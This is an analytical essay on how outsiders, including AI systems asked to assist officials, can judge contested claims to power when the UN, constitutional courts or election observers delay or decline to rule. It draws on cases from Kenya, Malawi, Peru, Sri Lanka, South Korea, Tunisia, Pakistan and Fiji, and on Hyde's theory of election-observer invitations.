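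Changing the rule would require amending the Charter, and all five permanent members would have to ratify the amendment. The alternatives are voluntary. For example, 130 member states have pledged not to vote against credible drafts intended to prevent or end atrocities. Of the permanent members, only France and the United Kingdom have made this pledge. It would not cover a stolen election or a bloodless coup.

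### What the General Assembly can do instead

The General Assembly has no veto, and it may make recommendations on peace and security. In November 1950, during the Korean War, it adopted a procedure called *Uniting for Peace*, which lets it take up a threat to peace when disagreement among the permanent members has stopped the Council from acting. Nine Council members can refer the matter to the Assembly, and no permanent member can block them because the vote is procedural. A majority of the Assembly can also start the process. If the Assembly is not in session, it can meet within 24 hours. Its recommendations need the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

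On 27 February 2022, two days after Russia's veto, the Council referred Ukraine to the Assembly, the first such referral since 1982. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, for a resolution that deplored Russia's aggression and demanded that its forces withdraw. Abstentions do not count towards the two-thirds requirement, so 97% of the counted votes supported the resolution.

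The Assembly could not oblige Russia to leave, but it published a finding that many governments treat as a reason to act, which makes it a ruling in the sense used here. The Assembly therefore ended the silence about Russia's aggression after five days, even though the Council remained deadlocked. It later came closer to the question of who may govern. Russia organised referendums on annexation in four occupied regions of Ukraine and, on 30 September 2022, vetoed a draft that would have condemned them. On 12 October the Assembly declared the referendums invalid by 143 votes to 5, again with 35 abstentions. If a Russian-appointed official in Kherson had asked an AI system to help staff the new regional administration that month, the system would have had a ruling that directly addressed Russia's claim to the region.

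An Assembly majority can reflect alliances as well as evidence. In these two cases the majority was large and included states from every region, which offers some reassurance. A narrow majority on a disputed election would deserve less weight, particularly if the Assembly had no information beyond what the voting states already had.

*Uniting for Peace* is no longer essential. The Assembly now meets throughout the year, and in practice it can discuss a matter while the Council is also dealing with it. In 2016, without using the procedure, it created a body to collect evidence of the most serious crimes in Syria. The main obstacle in a dispute over who governs is usually that too few states want to pass judgment.

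Another remedy applies automatically. Resolution 76/262, adopted without a vote on 26 April 2022, requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of a veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same situation. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the Assembly debated the Iran veto of 17 September 2026 on 1 October, the last permitted day. The countries that cast the veto may speak first. They don't have to explain the veto, but through the end of 2025 all of them had chosen to speak.

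The speeches in these debates help an outsider understand why a permanent member blocked a draft and how other governments saw it, but the debates end without a finding unless the Assembly also adopts a resolution. The debates have not made vetoes rare. Permanent members have blocked 20 draft resolutions and three amendments since the Assembly began requiring them.

The requirement also applies only when a permanent member casts a veto. A pocket veto or a weak statement does not trigger a debate, so the resolution would not have changed the Council's response to Myanmar in 2021 had it existed then. The requirement may also give a permanent member a small extra reason to threaten a veto in private, since a successful threat lets it avoid the public meeting.

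### A seat that nobody reassigns

The General Assembly relies on a Credentials Committee of nine member states when it decides whose delegates to seat. The committee examines the documents that delegations submit and reports back. China, Russia and the United States customarily sit on it, and it usually works by consensus, so disagreements among them can stall it even though none of them has a formal veto there.

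In 2021 the committee received rival claims to two countries' seats. Myanmar's army wanted to replace Kyaw Moe Tun, the elected government's ambassador, who had denounced the coup in the Assembly. The Taliban, who had taken Kabul in August, wanted to replace the delegation of the fallen Afghan republic. On 1 December the committee deferred both decisions, and the Assembly accepted its report five days later. The committee deferred them again in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

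Under the Assembly's rules, a representative whose credentials another member disputes keeps the seat, with full rights, until the Assembly decides. The deferrals, which were separate from the Council's failure to rule, therefore left the seats with delegations from governments that no longer controlled their capitals. The committee had not ruled the army or the Taliban illegitimate, but from the first day the deferrals denied them the right to vote in the Assembly and a platform they wanted.

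The Assembly left Kyaw Moe Tun in place as the existing representative without deciding between the claims, which an AI system could easily misread. It would be wrong to cite his continued presence as a UN finding that the elected government remained lawful, or to claim that the UN had treated the two sides alike. A system would also need to check the latest committee report, because a single decision can reverse his status.

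Deferral favours whoever appointed the sitting ambassador, so it does not always work against the person seizing power. After a coup, the ousted government has normally made the appointment, but when a president loses an election and refuses to leave, the president has. A rule that an AI system should follow the UN seat would therefore help defeated incumbents, even though it would hinder generals who stage coups.

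### An envoy who could rule without a vote: Côte d'Ivoire

Côte d'Ivoire avoided that outcome after its presidential election of November 2010, when the electoral commission named Ouattara the winner and the Constitutional Council named the incumbent, Gbagbo. On 23 December the Assembly accepted the credentials of Ouattara's ambassador. If it had deferred the decision, Gbagbo's ambassador would have kept the seat.

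The Assembly could act so quickly partly because the UN already had its own finding on the election. In July 2007 the Security Council had instructed the Secretary-General's special representative in the country to certify whether each stage of the electoral process met the conditions for an open, free, fair and transparent vote. Choi Young-jin, a South Korean diplomat, held that post in 2010. On 3 December, the day the Constitutional Council proclaimed Gbagbo the winner, he certified the result that the commission had announced.

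Choi had his own evidence, because the UN mission had collected the tally sheets on which polling stations recorded their counts. He said on 8 December that even if he accepted every complaint Gbagbo's side had filed, and discarded all the votes on the disputed sheets, Ouattara would still have won. This gives an outsider a reason to prefer the commission's result to the Constitutional Council's, and anyone who disagreed could dispute the arithmetic or the sheets.

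The timing of the mandate mattered as much as its content, because the Council's members agreed to it before anyone knew who would win, when no permanent member had a result to protect. After the vote, Choi could publish his finding without the Council's permission. A permanent member that disliked the finding could not have used its veto to stop him, because withdrawing the mandate would have required a new decision, which any other permanent member could have vetoed.

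Such mandates are rare. They require a Council that can agree in advance and a host country that lets the UN collect the evidence, which a government planning to steal an election has good reason to refuse. Certification did not persuade Gbagbo to leave. About 3,000 people died in the violence that followed, and Ouattara's forces captured him on 11 April 2011, after French and UN helicopters attacked his heavy weapons. But throughout the four months before his capture, banks deciding whose signature to honour and civil servants deciding whose orders to follow could consult a finding by someone who had examined the count.

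## Courts that rule late, decline to rule or do not exist

Unlike Choi in Côte d'Ivoire, a constitutional court has to wait until somebody sues. It must then gather evidence, often while the person whose power is in dispute remains in office.

### From filing to remedy

Kenya's Supreme Court decides disputes over presidential elections about as fast as a court can. Kenyans voted on 8 August 2017, and the electoral commission declared President Uhuru Kenyatta the winner. The case report *Raila Amolo Odinga v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission* records that his main opponent, Raila Odinga, filed a petition on 18 August. The constitution gives the court fourteen days to rule, and it used all of them. The judges finished the hearing after nine in the evening on 29 August. On 1 September, by four votes to two, they annulled the election and ordered a new one within 60 days.

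That order, the Supreme Court of Kenya's *Odinga & another v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission & 2 others* (2017), found irregularities and illegalities in the transmission of results, among other things. It gave no details because the judges had not had time to write them down. They delivered their reasons on 20 September, according to the case-law database judy.legal. For nineteen days, people outside the court could cite the ruling without being able to check the majority's reasoning.

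Most courts have no such deadline, and a case can lose time at every stage, starting with the wait for a claimant. On 14 March 2020 Spain's government declared a state of alarm because of the pandemic and confined people to their homes except for listed purposes. Critics objected that a state of alarm allows the government to limit fundamental rights but not to suspend them. Only a few claimants, such as a group of fifty members of parliament, can take such an objection directly to the Constitutional Court. Deputies from the Vox party did so on 28 April, 45 days after the decree. Two days later, in a separate case about the right to demonstrate, the court acknowledged that it was important to rule on how the decree affected fundamental rights, but held that it could not do so in that type of proceeding. It ruled on the deputies' challenge on 14 July 2021, in *Sentencia 148/2021*.

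Sometimes the disputed act takes away the claimant's standing, or right to sue. On 30 September 2019 Peru's president, Martín Vizcarra, dissolved Congress. The constitution allowed this if Congress had refused its confidence to two cabinets. Congress had not voted to refuse confidence a second time, but Vizcarra's government inferred a refusal when Congress went ahead with electing a constitutional judge. Under Peruvian law, a collective body can bring this kind of case only if its full membership approves, and the full Congress no longer existed. A smaller Permanent Commission, which survives a dissolution, approved most of the claim instead.

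Peru's Constitutional Court agreed to hear the challenge to the dissolution of Congress. *Auto 1* (2019) reasoned that the law could not demand a vote from a body that was not functioning, and that a dissolution decree would otherwise become immune from challenge as soon as it took effect. The court received the claim on 10 October, then settled the question of standing and admitted the case 19 days later, on 29 October. The government replied 24 days after that, on 22 November, and the judgment, *Caso sobre la disolución del Congreso de la República* (2020), followed after another 53 days, on 14 January.

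Malawi's case took much longer to reach judgment. On 27 May 2019 the electoral commission declared that President Peter Mutharika had won re-election with 1,940,709 votes, about 159,000 more than Lazarus Chakwera. Chakwera and the third-placed candidate, Saulos Chilima, filed separate petitions with separate judges. The High Court joined the two cases, decided that they raised constitutional questions and referred them to the Chief Justice. The Chief Justice's certificate meant that at least three judges had to hear the case, and five heard it. The parties then exchanged documents and sworn statements, some of which raised new issues. On 3 February 2020 the judges annulled the election and ordered another within 150 days. Mutharika and the commission appealed, and the Malawi Supreme Court of Appeal settled the matter in *MSCA Constitutional Appeal No. 1 of 2020* on 8 May, almost a year after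 the vote.

Even then a court has to decide what follows from its ruling. The Malawian judges who annulled the election held that the president and vice president from before the vote returned to office. These were Mutharika and Chilima, one of the men who had sued him. One appeal judge disagreed, writing that the annulment left both offices vacant and that the cabinet should choose an acting president, who could not be Mutharika. Malawi's election law was clearer about what a president had already done. A declaration that he was not duly elected does not invalidate his earlier acts. Under that law, the president's dismissal of the governors in the opening example would not have become void merely because a court later annulled his election.

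### What the courts could still undo

The table shows the number of days from the disputed act to the first ruling on its lawfulness. For the two elections, the count starts on polling day.

| Disputed act | Ruling | Days | What could still be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka: dissolution of parliament, 9 November 2018 | Unconstitutional, 13 December 2018 | 34 | Nearly everything, because the court had suspended the dissolution after 4 days |
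| Kenya: presidential election, 8 August 2017 | Annulled, 1 September 2017 | 24 | The election itself |
| Peru: dissolution of Congress, 30 September 2019 | Upheld, 14 January 2020 | 106 | Very little, with the replacement election 12 days away |
| South Korea: martial law, 3 December 2024 | President removed, 4 April 2025 | 122 | The rest of his term; martial law had ended within hours |
| Malawi: presidential election, 21 May 2019 | Annulled, 3 February 2020 | 258 | The rest of the term, but not what the president had already done |
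| Spain: state of alarm, 14 March 2020 | Partly struck down, 14 July 2021 | 487 | Some penalties, but not the confinement |

The number of days a court took is a poor guide to the entry in the last column. Peru's court took less than half as long as Malawi's but had far less left to decide. A Malawian president serves five years, so most of the disputed term remained. Peru's constitution required a new congressional election within four months of the dissolution, and the judges said when they admitted the case that their judgment would not affect the election timetable. One of them, Ernesto Blume, objected that this took away the ruling's effect before the court had heard the arguments.

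José Luis Sardón, another of the seven judges, considered the dissolution unconstitutional, but he argued that the court could not bring the old Congress back, since that would revive an unsustainable political conflict, and that the election had to go ahead because it was only days away. He proposed to condemn the dissolution, let the election stand and bar Vizcarra from running in 2021. Under his proposal, the dissolved Congress would have won its case but stayed dissolved. The court upheld the dissolution by four votes to three. The judges also had an interest in the outcome, because Congress had been about to elect replacements for six of them. According to the *Aclaración* (2020) of Peru's Constitutional Court, the claimant asked for clarification of the judgment on 27 January, the day after the election, and the court replied in May.

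Spain's first state of alarm ended on 21 June 2020, more than a year before the ruling. The court struck down the restrictions on movement and the health minister's power to vary the rules on business closures, but people had already spent weeks at home. It mostly left final court judgments and official decisions in place, with an exception for some penalties. The second state of alarm lasted from 25 October 2020 to May 2021. The court's ruling on it, *Sentencia 183/2021* (2021), came on 27 October 2021.

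South Korea's parliament stopped martial law before the court ruled. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it late on 3 December 2024, and within about three hours the National Assembly voted to end it, which constitutionally obliged him to lift it. Anyone asked to draft orders for the troops that night had no judgment to consult, but soon had a binding parliamentary vote. The court separately decided whether Yoon could remain president. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that he was removed on 4 April 2025, and Sobhan (2025), in *South Korean court upholds impeachment of Yoon Suk Yeol*, noted that an election had to follow within 60 days.

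In the Korean case, the court also nearly had too few judges. Removing a president takes six votes, and when the Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, only six of the court's nine seats were filled, so any one judge could have kept him in office. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, declined to appoint the three judges the Assembly had chosen. His successor as acting president appointed two of them, and the eight judges decided the case unanimously. JURIST's *South Korea Constitutional Court reinstates impeached prime minister Han as acting president* (2025) reports that four justices considered Han's refusal unconstitutional. Leaving seats empty is an easy way to stop a court from ruling, and it attracts less attention than closing the court.

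### Orders that hold things in place

A court that is not ready to rule can issue an interim measure, a temporary order that protects the existing position until it decides the case. Sri Lanka's Supreme Court did this in November 2018. President Maithripala Sirisena had replaced the prime minister, Ranil Wickremesinghe, with Mahinda Rajapaksa, who could not show that he had a majority. On 9 November Sirisena dissolved parliament and called an election for 5 January.

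The challengers' main argument was that the constitution let a president dissolve parliament only after four years and six months, unless parliament itself asked for a dissolution (Centre for Policy Alternatives, 2018). Parliament had not asked, and it was little more than three years old. The Centre, a think tank that brought one of the cases, filed its papers on 12 November. The next day three judges suspended the dissolution, according to the Sri Lankan newspaper Daily FT. Parliament met the day after that and voted against Rajapaksa. On 13 December seven judges ruled unanimously that the dissolution was unconstitutional. The Centre's *CPA Statement on Supreme Court Decision on Proclamation Dissolving Parliament* (2018) called the judgment historic. Wickremesinghe returned as prime minister three days after the ruling.

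Without the suspension, the judgment would have come 23 days before an election, with the campaign under way and no parliament sitting. The judges would have been in much the same position as Peru's judges a year later. The cases differed in that the Sri Lankan text contained a number anyone could check, but the Peruvian judges disagreed about whether Congress had refused its confidence. A quick order is easier to justify when the final answer looks fairly clear. It also requires judges who are willing to defy the president. Gomez (2019), in *The Courts Respond to Executive Tyranny in Sri Lanka*, credits a 2015 constitutional amendment with making the judiciary more independent.

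An interim measure can also delay a ruling's effects. After losing in February 2020, Mutharika and Malawi's electoral commission asked the judges to suspend the annulment while they appealed. The High Court of Malawi's *Ruling on Application for Suspension of Judgment* weighed the principle that the winner of a case should normally get what the court has awarded against the principle that an appeal should not become pointless before it is heard. Malawian precedent gives more weight to the first and requires the losing side to justify a suspension. The judges added that these rules came from private disputes and needed care in a case about the presidency. Mutharika argued that if he won both the appeal and the new election, the money spent on that election would have been wasted. The court refused the suspension on 12 February. Two days later the commission announced in the Malawi Government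 Gazette's *General Notice No. 10* (2020) that Mutharika had not been duly elected.

The "existing position" is not always obvious. In Sri Lanka it was the parliament that had been sitting until 9 November. In the interior ministry official's country, it might mean the president stays in office, which helps him if he lost the election. But it might also mean the governors stay in their posts, which would stop him from using the dispute to replace people who might disobey him. A court could order both. An AI system told to preserve the existing position would also have to choose what to preserve.

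South Korea's constitution decides in advance that an impeached official is suspended from power immediately and until the court rules. Korea Pro counts 111 days between Yoon's impeachment and the verdict, during which the court held two preliminary sessions and 11 hearings and questioned 16 witnesses. Yoon was suspended throughout, so he could not use the delay to keep governing. But automatic suspension can also punish officials whom the court later clears. The Assembly impeached Han on 27 December, partly over the judges he had not appointed. On 24 March, after he had been suspended for 87 days, only one of the eight justices voted to remove him, and he resumed his duties.

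### Courts that decline to decide

In 1842 Rhode Island had two governments. The older one ruled under a royal charter of 1663, and voting was mostly limited to landowners. Its opponents held their own convention, put a new constitution to a popular vote and elected Thomas Dorr as governor. The charter government declared martial law, and its militiamen broke into the house of Martin Luther, who supported Dorr. Luther sued them for trespass. They replied that they had acted under lawful orders, so the suit required the judges to say which government had been legitimate.

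In *Luther v. Borden*, decided in January 1849, the United States Supreme Court declined to rule on whether Rhode Island's charter government had been lawful. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that Congress had to decide which government of a state was the established one, and that the courts had to follow its decision. Congress had let the president act for it in such emergencies, and President John Tyler had recognised the charter governor. Taney also worried that if the charter government had been unlawful, so were the taxes it had collected, the salaries it had paid and the sentences its courts had passed. By then Rhode Island had adopted another constitution, and the charter government no longer existed.

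Taney's abstention gave outsiders some guidance, because he named the body whose decision counted. It still favored one side in effect, since Luther lost and the militiamen escaped liability. Courts elsewhere have taken the opposite view of similar questions. In their verdict on Yoon, the South Korean judges first considered whether they could review a declaration of martial law, and concluded that they could in an impeachment trial, according to the translation in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*.

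The Indian constitutional lawyer Gautam Bhatia describes a less open kind of abstention, which he calls judicial evasion. The court leaves a case undecided, without declaring the question off limits, while the government carries out the policy under challenge. By the time the court rules, the challengers have little left to win. The government gets most of the benefit of a favourable ruling, and the judges can go years without giving reasons for one.

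India's Supreme Court ruled late on Kashmir and left one question undecided. In August 2019 India's government ended the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir, and parliament voted to split the state into two territories under federal control. The split took effect on 31 October. The court upheld the end of the special status on 11 December 2023, more than four years later. It declined to decide whether parliament could turn a whole state into federal territories, because the government's lawyer had assured the judges that Jammu and Kashmir would become a state again.

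Courts can be slow for innocent reasons. India's Supreme Court has tens of thousands of pending cases, and the largest constitutional questions need benches of five or more judges, who then have less time for other cases. Judges may also fear that a government will ignore them, and a court that loses one confrontation may find it harder to win the next. In the 1960s, the American legal scholar Alexander Bickel argued that a court protects its authority partly by choosing when not to decide. Bhatia's criticism still largely holds, because it concerns the effects of the delay rather than the judges' reasons for it.

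The same court can be very quick. In May 2018 the governor of the Indian state of Karnataka invited B. S. Yediyurappa to form a government and gave him fifteen days to prove that he had a majority. His opponents went to the Supreme Court, which heard them in the middle of the night. On 18 May the judges ordered a vote in the state assembly for the following day, and Yediyurappa resigned before it took place. The judges only had to bring forward the vote that would show who deserved to govern, without deciding that themselves. An outsider who wants to know whether a court is evading a case can therefore check how fast it has handled others that were equally urgent.

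### A court without judges: Tunisia

Tunisia's 2014 constitution required parliament to set up a Constitutional Court within a year of the first elections. Parliament had to choose four of the twelve judges by a two-thirds majority, and by 2021 its parties had agreed on only one. When parliament passed a law to lower the threshold that spring, President Kais Saied refused to sign it, arguing that the deadline for creating the court had passed long ago.

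On 25 July 2021 Saied dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament. He relied on Article 80 of the constitution, which gave the president exceptional powers in the face of imminent danger. After thirty days, the article allowed the speaker or thirty members of parliament to ask the Constitutional Court whether the danger still existed. The court would have had fifteen days to answer, but it did not exist. Saied extended the measures indefinitely in August, began to rule by decree in September, and dissolved parliament in March 2022.

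The parties had failed for years to agree on judges for the Constitutional Court, and Saied, who benefited from its absence, had helped to keep it from being formed. A rule that an AI system should wait for the court would have let him act without limit. Article 80 said that parliament should remain in session throughout the emergency, which is hard to reconcile with his suspending it. An AI system that relied on this text would be interpreting the constitution for itself, though on one of the easier points.

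With no Constitutional Court in Tunisia to rule, a Tunisian lawyer took the case to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, whose jurisdiction Tunisia had accepted. On 22 September 2022, 424 days after Saied suspended parliament, the court found that his decrees violated Tunisians' rights. It ordered Tunisia to repeal them, create the Constitutional Court and return to constitutional democracy within two years. Saied had already replaced the constitution by referendum in July, and he did not comply.

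### Whom delay favours

These cases support the argument that delay favours whoever holds power. While a case is pending, the incumbent can make appointments, spend money, arrest people and call elections, but the challenger can do little except argue. Other people then rely on what the incumbent has done, as when candidates campaign, citizens vote and officials take up new posts. Reversing the original act would harm these people too, so even a judge who thinks it unlawful has a reason to let it stand. An incumbent who expects this has a reason to prolong the case.

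Sardón's opinion is good evidence for the third step, and Taney reasoned similarly about taxes and sentences. But the argument holds only if the incumbent keeps control during the case, and a suspension can end that control, as it did for Yoon. A president can also make less permanent than the argument implies. Mutharika governed for more than eight months after the disputed election and still lost his office.

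One reply is that slow courts decide better. In Kenya, Justice Ojwang, who dissented, called much of the evidence behind the majority's decision "largely unascertained". The repeat election did not settle the dispute. Odinga withdrew and urged his supporters to boycott it, violence prevented voting in 25 constituencies, and Kenyatta won about 98% of the valid votes, according to the Supreme Court of Kenya's *Mwau & 2 others v Independent Electoral & Boundaries Commission* (2017). The judges upheld that result on 20 November, in *Harun Mwau vs IEBC and 3 others* (2017), and again gave their reasons three weeks later. Malawi's judges took longer and published their reasons with the ruling, and an appeal court upheld the annulment. All the main candidates took part in the new election of June 2020. Chakwera won with about 59% of the vote, and Mutharika left office.

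This fits the reply, but two elections are too few to establish it. Malawi also allowed 150 days for its new election, while Kenya allowed 60, and the extra time to organise may have mattered more than the extra time to judge. The reply works best when somebody has stopped the harm in the meantime. A month of deliberation did Sri Lanka very little harm because parliament was sitting throughout.

The other reply is that a late ruling still deters the next person. Spain's Constitutional Court took this view of its own work when it said its interpretation could set guidelines for future action. Pakistan and Fiji are harder cases for this view, because in each country a court condemned a seizure of power and a military officer later carried out another.

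General Yahya Khan took control of Pakistan in March 1969 and resigned in December 1971, after losing a war with India. In April 1972, in *Asma Jilani v. Government of the Punjab*, the Supreme Court called him a usurper and held that his martial law had been illegal. The ruling came too late to affect Yahya's rule but in time to help the people in the case, because his civilian successor, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, was still detaining opponents under martial law rules. The judges held the detentions unlawful. To avoid chaos, they left many of Yahya's other acts in force.

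The deterrent did not last long. A new constitution in 1973 made it high treason to overthrow the constitutional order by force, but General Zia-ul-Haq deposed Bhutto in July 1977. He announced that the constitution was in abeyance rather than abolished, perhaps to avoid the treason clause. He replaced the chief justice while the case against the takeover was pending, and that November the Supreme Court upheld the takeover as a necessity.

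Faster rulings would not have helped in Pakistan. In 1958 the same court took only twenty days to accept a declaration of martial law, on the theory that a successful revolution makes its own law. Both times the judges ruled within months, while the new ruler was still in power, they endorsed him. They condemned a general only after he had lost power. An early ruling can therefore be worse than none, because the person who seized power can cite it as an endorsement to everyone else, including any AI system that defers to courts.

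After a coup in Fiji in May 2000, the army commander, Frank Bainimarama, declared the 1997 constitution abolished. In March 2001 the Court of Appeal held that it remained in force, and the interim government responded by holding elections under it later that year. This is the best case for a late ruling, because the court's decision came nine months later and still changed what the people in power did.

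It did not deter Bainimarama. In December 2006 he overthrew the elected prime minister, Laisenia Qarase, though this time he claimed the constitution was still in force. Like Zia, he seems to have avoided the step the law had singled out while doing much the same thing by other means. In October 2008 the High Court accepted the new government as lawful. The Court of Appeal overturned that decision on 9 April 2009, more than two years after the coup, but chose about the mildest remedy it could. It advised the president to appoint an independent caretaker to take the country to elections, and did not reinstate Qarase.

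The next day the president abolished the constitution and dismissed every judge in the country. A day later he reappointed Bainimarama as prime minister, and Fiji held no election until September 2014. If the court had ruled earlier, the government might have been weaker, but the judges might also have been dismissed sooner. Nobody could enforce the ruling any longer, but it was public and still had some use for people whom the government asked for help. An official who wanted an AI system to draft the judges' dismissal letters on 10 April 2009 would have been acting for a government that an appeal court had found unlawful the day before.

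## What an arbiter's silence is evidence of

Someone who has to act before any ruling arrives may still learn something from why there is none. Iran held its 2009 presidential election without international observers, and many people abroad took their absence as a sign of fraud. Susan Hyde's *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011) quotes President Barack Obama as saying that because "we didn't have international observers on the ground", nobody could be definite about what had happened at the polls. Senator Joseph Lieberman went further and gave the government's refusal to admit observers as one reason he believed it had stolen the election.

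Lieberman's reasoning is an argument from silence. Written out in full, it runs:

1. An honest government gains from having observers, because a good report helps to convince people who doubt the result.
2. Observers cost an honest government little, because they will find no fraud to report.
3. An honest government will therefore nearly always let observers in.
4. A government that intends to cheat has a reason to keep them out.
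5. This government kept them out, so it probably intended to cheat.

The conclusion is only a probability, and it collapses if honest governments refuse observers about as often as dishonest ones do.

### Hyde's signalling theory

Hyde uses the economics of used cars to explain how the premises came to be true of many countries. Buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one, so the owner of a good car needs some proof, such as a warranty, that would be expensive for the owner of a bad car to copy. Foreign governments face a similar problem when they want to direct aid, trade or membership of international organisations towards countries that are becoming democratic, since any ruler can claim to be a democrat.

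Her theory divides rulers into true democrats, who keep to the rules and leave office if they lose, and pseudo-democrats, who hold elections but cheat when they are not sure of winning. A true democrat who invites observers faces only some complaints at home about foreign meddling, while a pseudo-democrat also risks exposure and has to spend more on hiding the fraud.

On this theory, the significance of a missing observer mission depends on what other governments are doing at the time. In 1958 the democratising government of Costa Rica and the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista each asked the United Nations and the Organization of American States for observers. Both organisations refused both requests, so the absence of observers that year was no evidence about either ruler. During the Cold War the United States and its allies rewarded democracy mainly in countries that were already anti-communist,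 and Nicaragua was the only Soviet ally to invite observers before 1989. Once the Cold War ended, many more governments could hope for such rewards. True democrats invited observers, and foreign governments came to expect this of them. Pseudo-democrats then had to invite observers too, because refusing would have exposed them, while inviting observers left some chance of fooling them.

Hyde tested this on 1,759 elections in 157 countries between 1960 and 2006. By 2006, observers attended more than 80% of the world's elections. The increase was sharpest for elections organised by transitional governments, which outsiders had most reason to doubt. Observers attended 23% of these elections before 1988 and all of them after 1995. In a statistical analysis of 710 elections from 1991 to 2005, governments were more likely to invite observers if their commitment to democracy was uncertain, and if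 a larger share of their foreign aid went to promoting democracy. Countries that received more American military aid were less likely to invite observers, which fits the theory because they had another source of support.

Hyde also looked for direct evidence that observers hurt cheats more than honest candidates. In Armenia's 2003 presidential election, observers visited polling stations almost at random. President Robert Kocharian, whom she treats as a pseudo-democrat, did much worse at the stations they visited. In Indonesia in 2004, in an election widely considered democratic, Hyde worked with observers who followed randomised routes. President Megawati Sukarnoputri received more votes where the observers went, though she lost the election and handed over power. Two elections are a small sample, but they are better evidence on this point than comparisons between countries, because governments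 that expect a clean and competitive vote may be more likely to invite observers.

### How far a silence should change someone's mind

In Hyde's model every true democrat invites observers, so a government that refuses them must be a pseudo-democrat. In practice some honest governments also refuse, and the usual tool for taking them into account is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false.

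Suppose, using invented figures, that before considering the silence someone puts the chance that a president holds power illegitimately at 30%, and that half of illegitimate presidents keep observers out but only 2% of legitimate ones do. Out of 1,000 such disputes, 300 presidents would be illegitimate, and 150 of them would exclude observers. Of the 700 legitimate presidents, 14 would. Of the 164 presidents who exclude observers, 150 are illegitimate, so learning that a president has excluded them raises the probability of illegitimacy from 30% to about 91%.

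The same calculation works in odds. A probability of 30% means odds of 30 to 70. Multiplying the 30 by the likelihood ratio of 25 gives odds of 750 to 70, or about 91% again. The table applies the method to a veto and to a slow court, also with invented figures.

| Kind of silence | How often, if power is illegitimate | How often, if power is legitimate | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
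| Government excludes observers | 50% | 2% | 25 | about 91% |
| Permanent member vetoes a Security Council draft | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | about 39% |
| Court has not yet ruled | 60% | 60% | 1 | 30% |

The results differ so much because different people caused the silence. A government that excludes observers knows whether it plans to cheat, and can exclude them for that reason. A permanent member that casts a veto has its own interests, and may not know or care who won. A court with a full docket would be just as slow if the president had won honestly.

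Who caused an arbiter's silence, and why, matters more than what the silence is called. If a president has left seats on the court empty so that it cannot sit, the delay resembles exclusion and deserves a likelihood ratio above 1. Anyone who multiplies several ratios must also check that the silences had separate causes. A government that refuses both ODIHR and the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly has usually made a single decision, so the two refusals should count once.

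The starting figure also matters. If the chance of illegitimacy was initially only 5%, the same exclusion raises it to about 57%. Whether an AI system should help the president also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Honest reasons for an election without observers

The ratio of 25 depends mostly on the guess that only 2% of legitimate governments keep observers out. If the true figure were 10%, the ratio would fall to 5 and the result to 68%.

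Some honest governments have little to gain from observers because nobody doubts their elections. Hyde found that few established democracies invited any before 2000. This has largely changed in the OSCE region, where ODIHR had done some kind of election work in all but one participating state by mid-2025, according to the Security and Human Rights Monitor. A refusal there is therefore unusual and stronger evidence than it would be elsewhere. There were exceptions even after the practice had spread. For example, Benin, one of Africa's more democratic countries at the time, invited observers to its other elections but not to its 2003 legislative election.

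Observers can also decline to come. Hyde lists 14 countries, excluding established democracies, that never invited observers between 2000 and 2006. The list includes Guinea, but she also reports that Guinea invited the European Union in 2002 and the EU declined to send a mission. Anyone who counts every missing mission as a government's refusal will sometimes blame the government for the observers' decision.

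Several others on her list, including Cuba, North Korea and Oman, held elections without real competition between parties. Their refusal adds almost nothing to what the lack of competition already shows. *Blaming the Refs* (Özkaraca and Pratt, 2026) similarly notes that countries restricting observers tend to be already known for serious irregularities. Someone whose starting figure reflects that reputation should use a lower ratio, or they will count the same evidence twice.

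When an arbiter's silence is put down to a shortage of money, the government under judgment may have helped to cause the shortage. The OSCE's budget needs the consent of all 57 participating states, and the organisation had no approved budget from 2021 until March 2026 (Liechtenstein, 2026, *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock*). Russia had vetoed earlier budgets over disagreements about ODIHR and election monitoring, according to The Organization for World Peace's *OSCE Resolves Long-Standing Fiscal Deadlock In A New 2026 Budget*. The United States demanded cuts of more than 10%, and the new budget came to about €123 million, some €15 million less than in 2021. Six months later, an American official gave the OSCE's limited resources as a reason for not inviting it to the midterms.

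A government may also sincerely distrust the arbiter. Moscow has accused the OSCE of being "taken over by the West", according to Reuters' *OSCE nations agree on first budget in five years* (2026). The accusation suits Moscow, but there is some evidence for the general worry. Using case studies and a global dataset, Kelley found in *Election Observers and Their Biases* that monitors' assessments are not always as free of politics as they are meant to be. In E-International Relations' *Mimicking Democracy Promotion*, an Austrian who observed elections for the OSCE describes assessing polling stations in Kazakhstan with a partner when neither spoke Kazakh or Russian.

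A government's distrust of ODIHR explains why it would refuse ODIHR's observers, but not why it would also turn away every other independent observer, or detain its own citizens for watching the vote, as Belarus did in 2020. An outsider can therefore check whether the government accepted another credible mission, let citizen groups into polling stations and published each station's count. If it did all three, people had other ways to catch it cheating, so its refusal of ODIHR is much weaker evidence against it.

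Vetoes need even more caution because permanent members protect their allies whether or not those allies won honestly. In the example, a veto still has a ratio slightly above 1, because a veto requires a draft, and governments are more likely to write a condemnation and find nine votes for it when there is something to condemn. Most of the evidence comes from the draft and the members who supported it. The veto itself mainly shows that the ruler has an ally among the permanent members. A usurper without such an ally may face a resolution instead, so the absence of a veto does not show that a ruler took power legitimately.

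### Inviting lenient observers

The argument from silence also gives dishonest rulers a reason to invite observers who are unlikely to object, since outsiders who accept the argument will treat a refusal to invite any as a confession.

Hyde describes several versions of this that President Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe tried. In 2000 he issued a general invitation and then kept changing the conditions until election day, barring non-governmental organisations and anyone from the United Kingdom. In 2002 he barred observers from six European countries, and the EU abandoned its mission and imposed sanctions. The Organisation of African Unity called that election "transparent, credible, free and fair". But the Commonwealth, which had also sent observers, condemned the vote and suspended Zimbabwe for a year.

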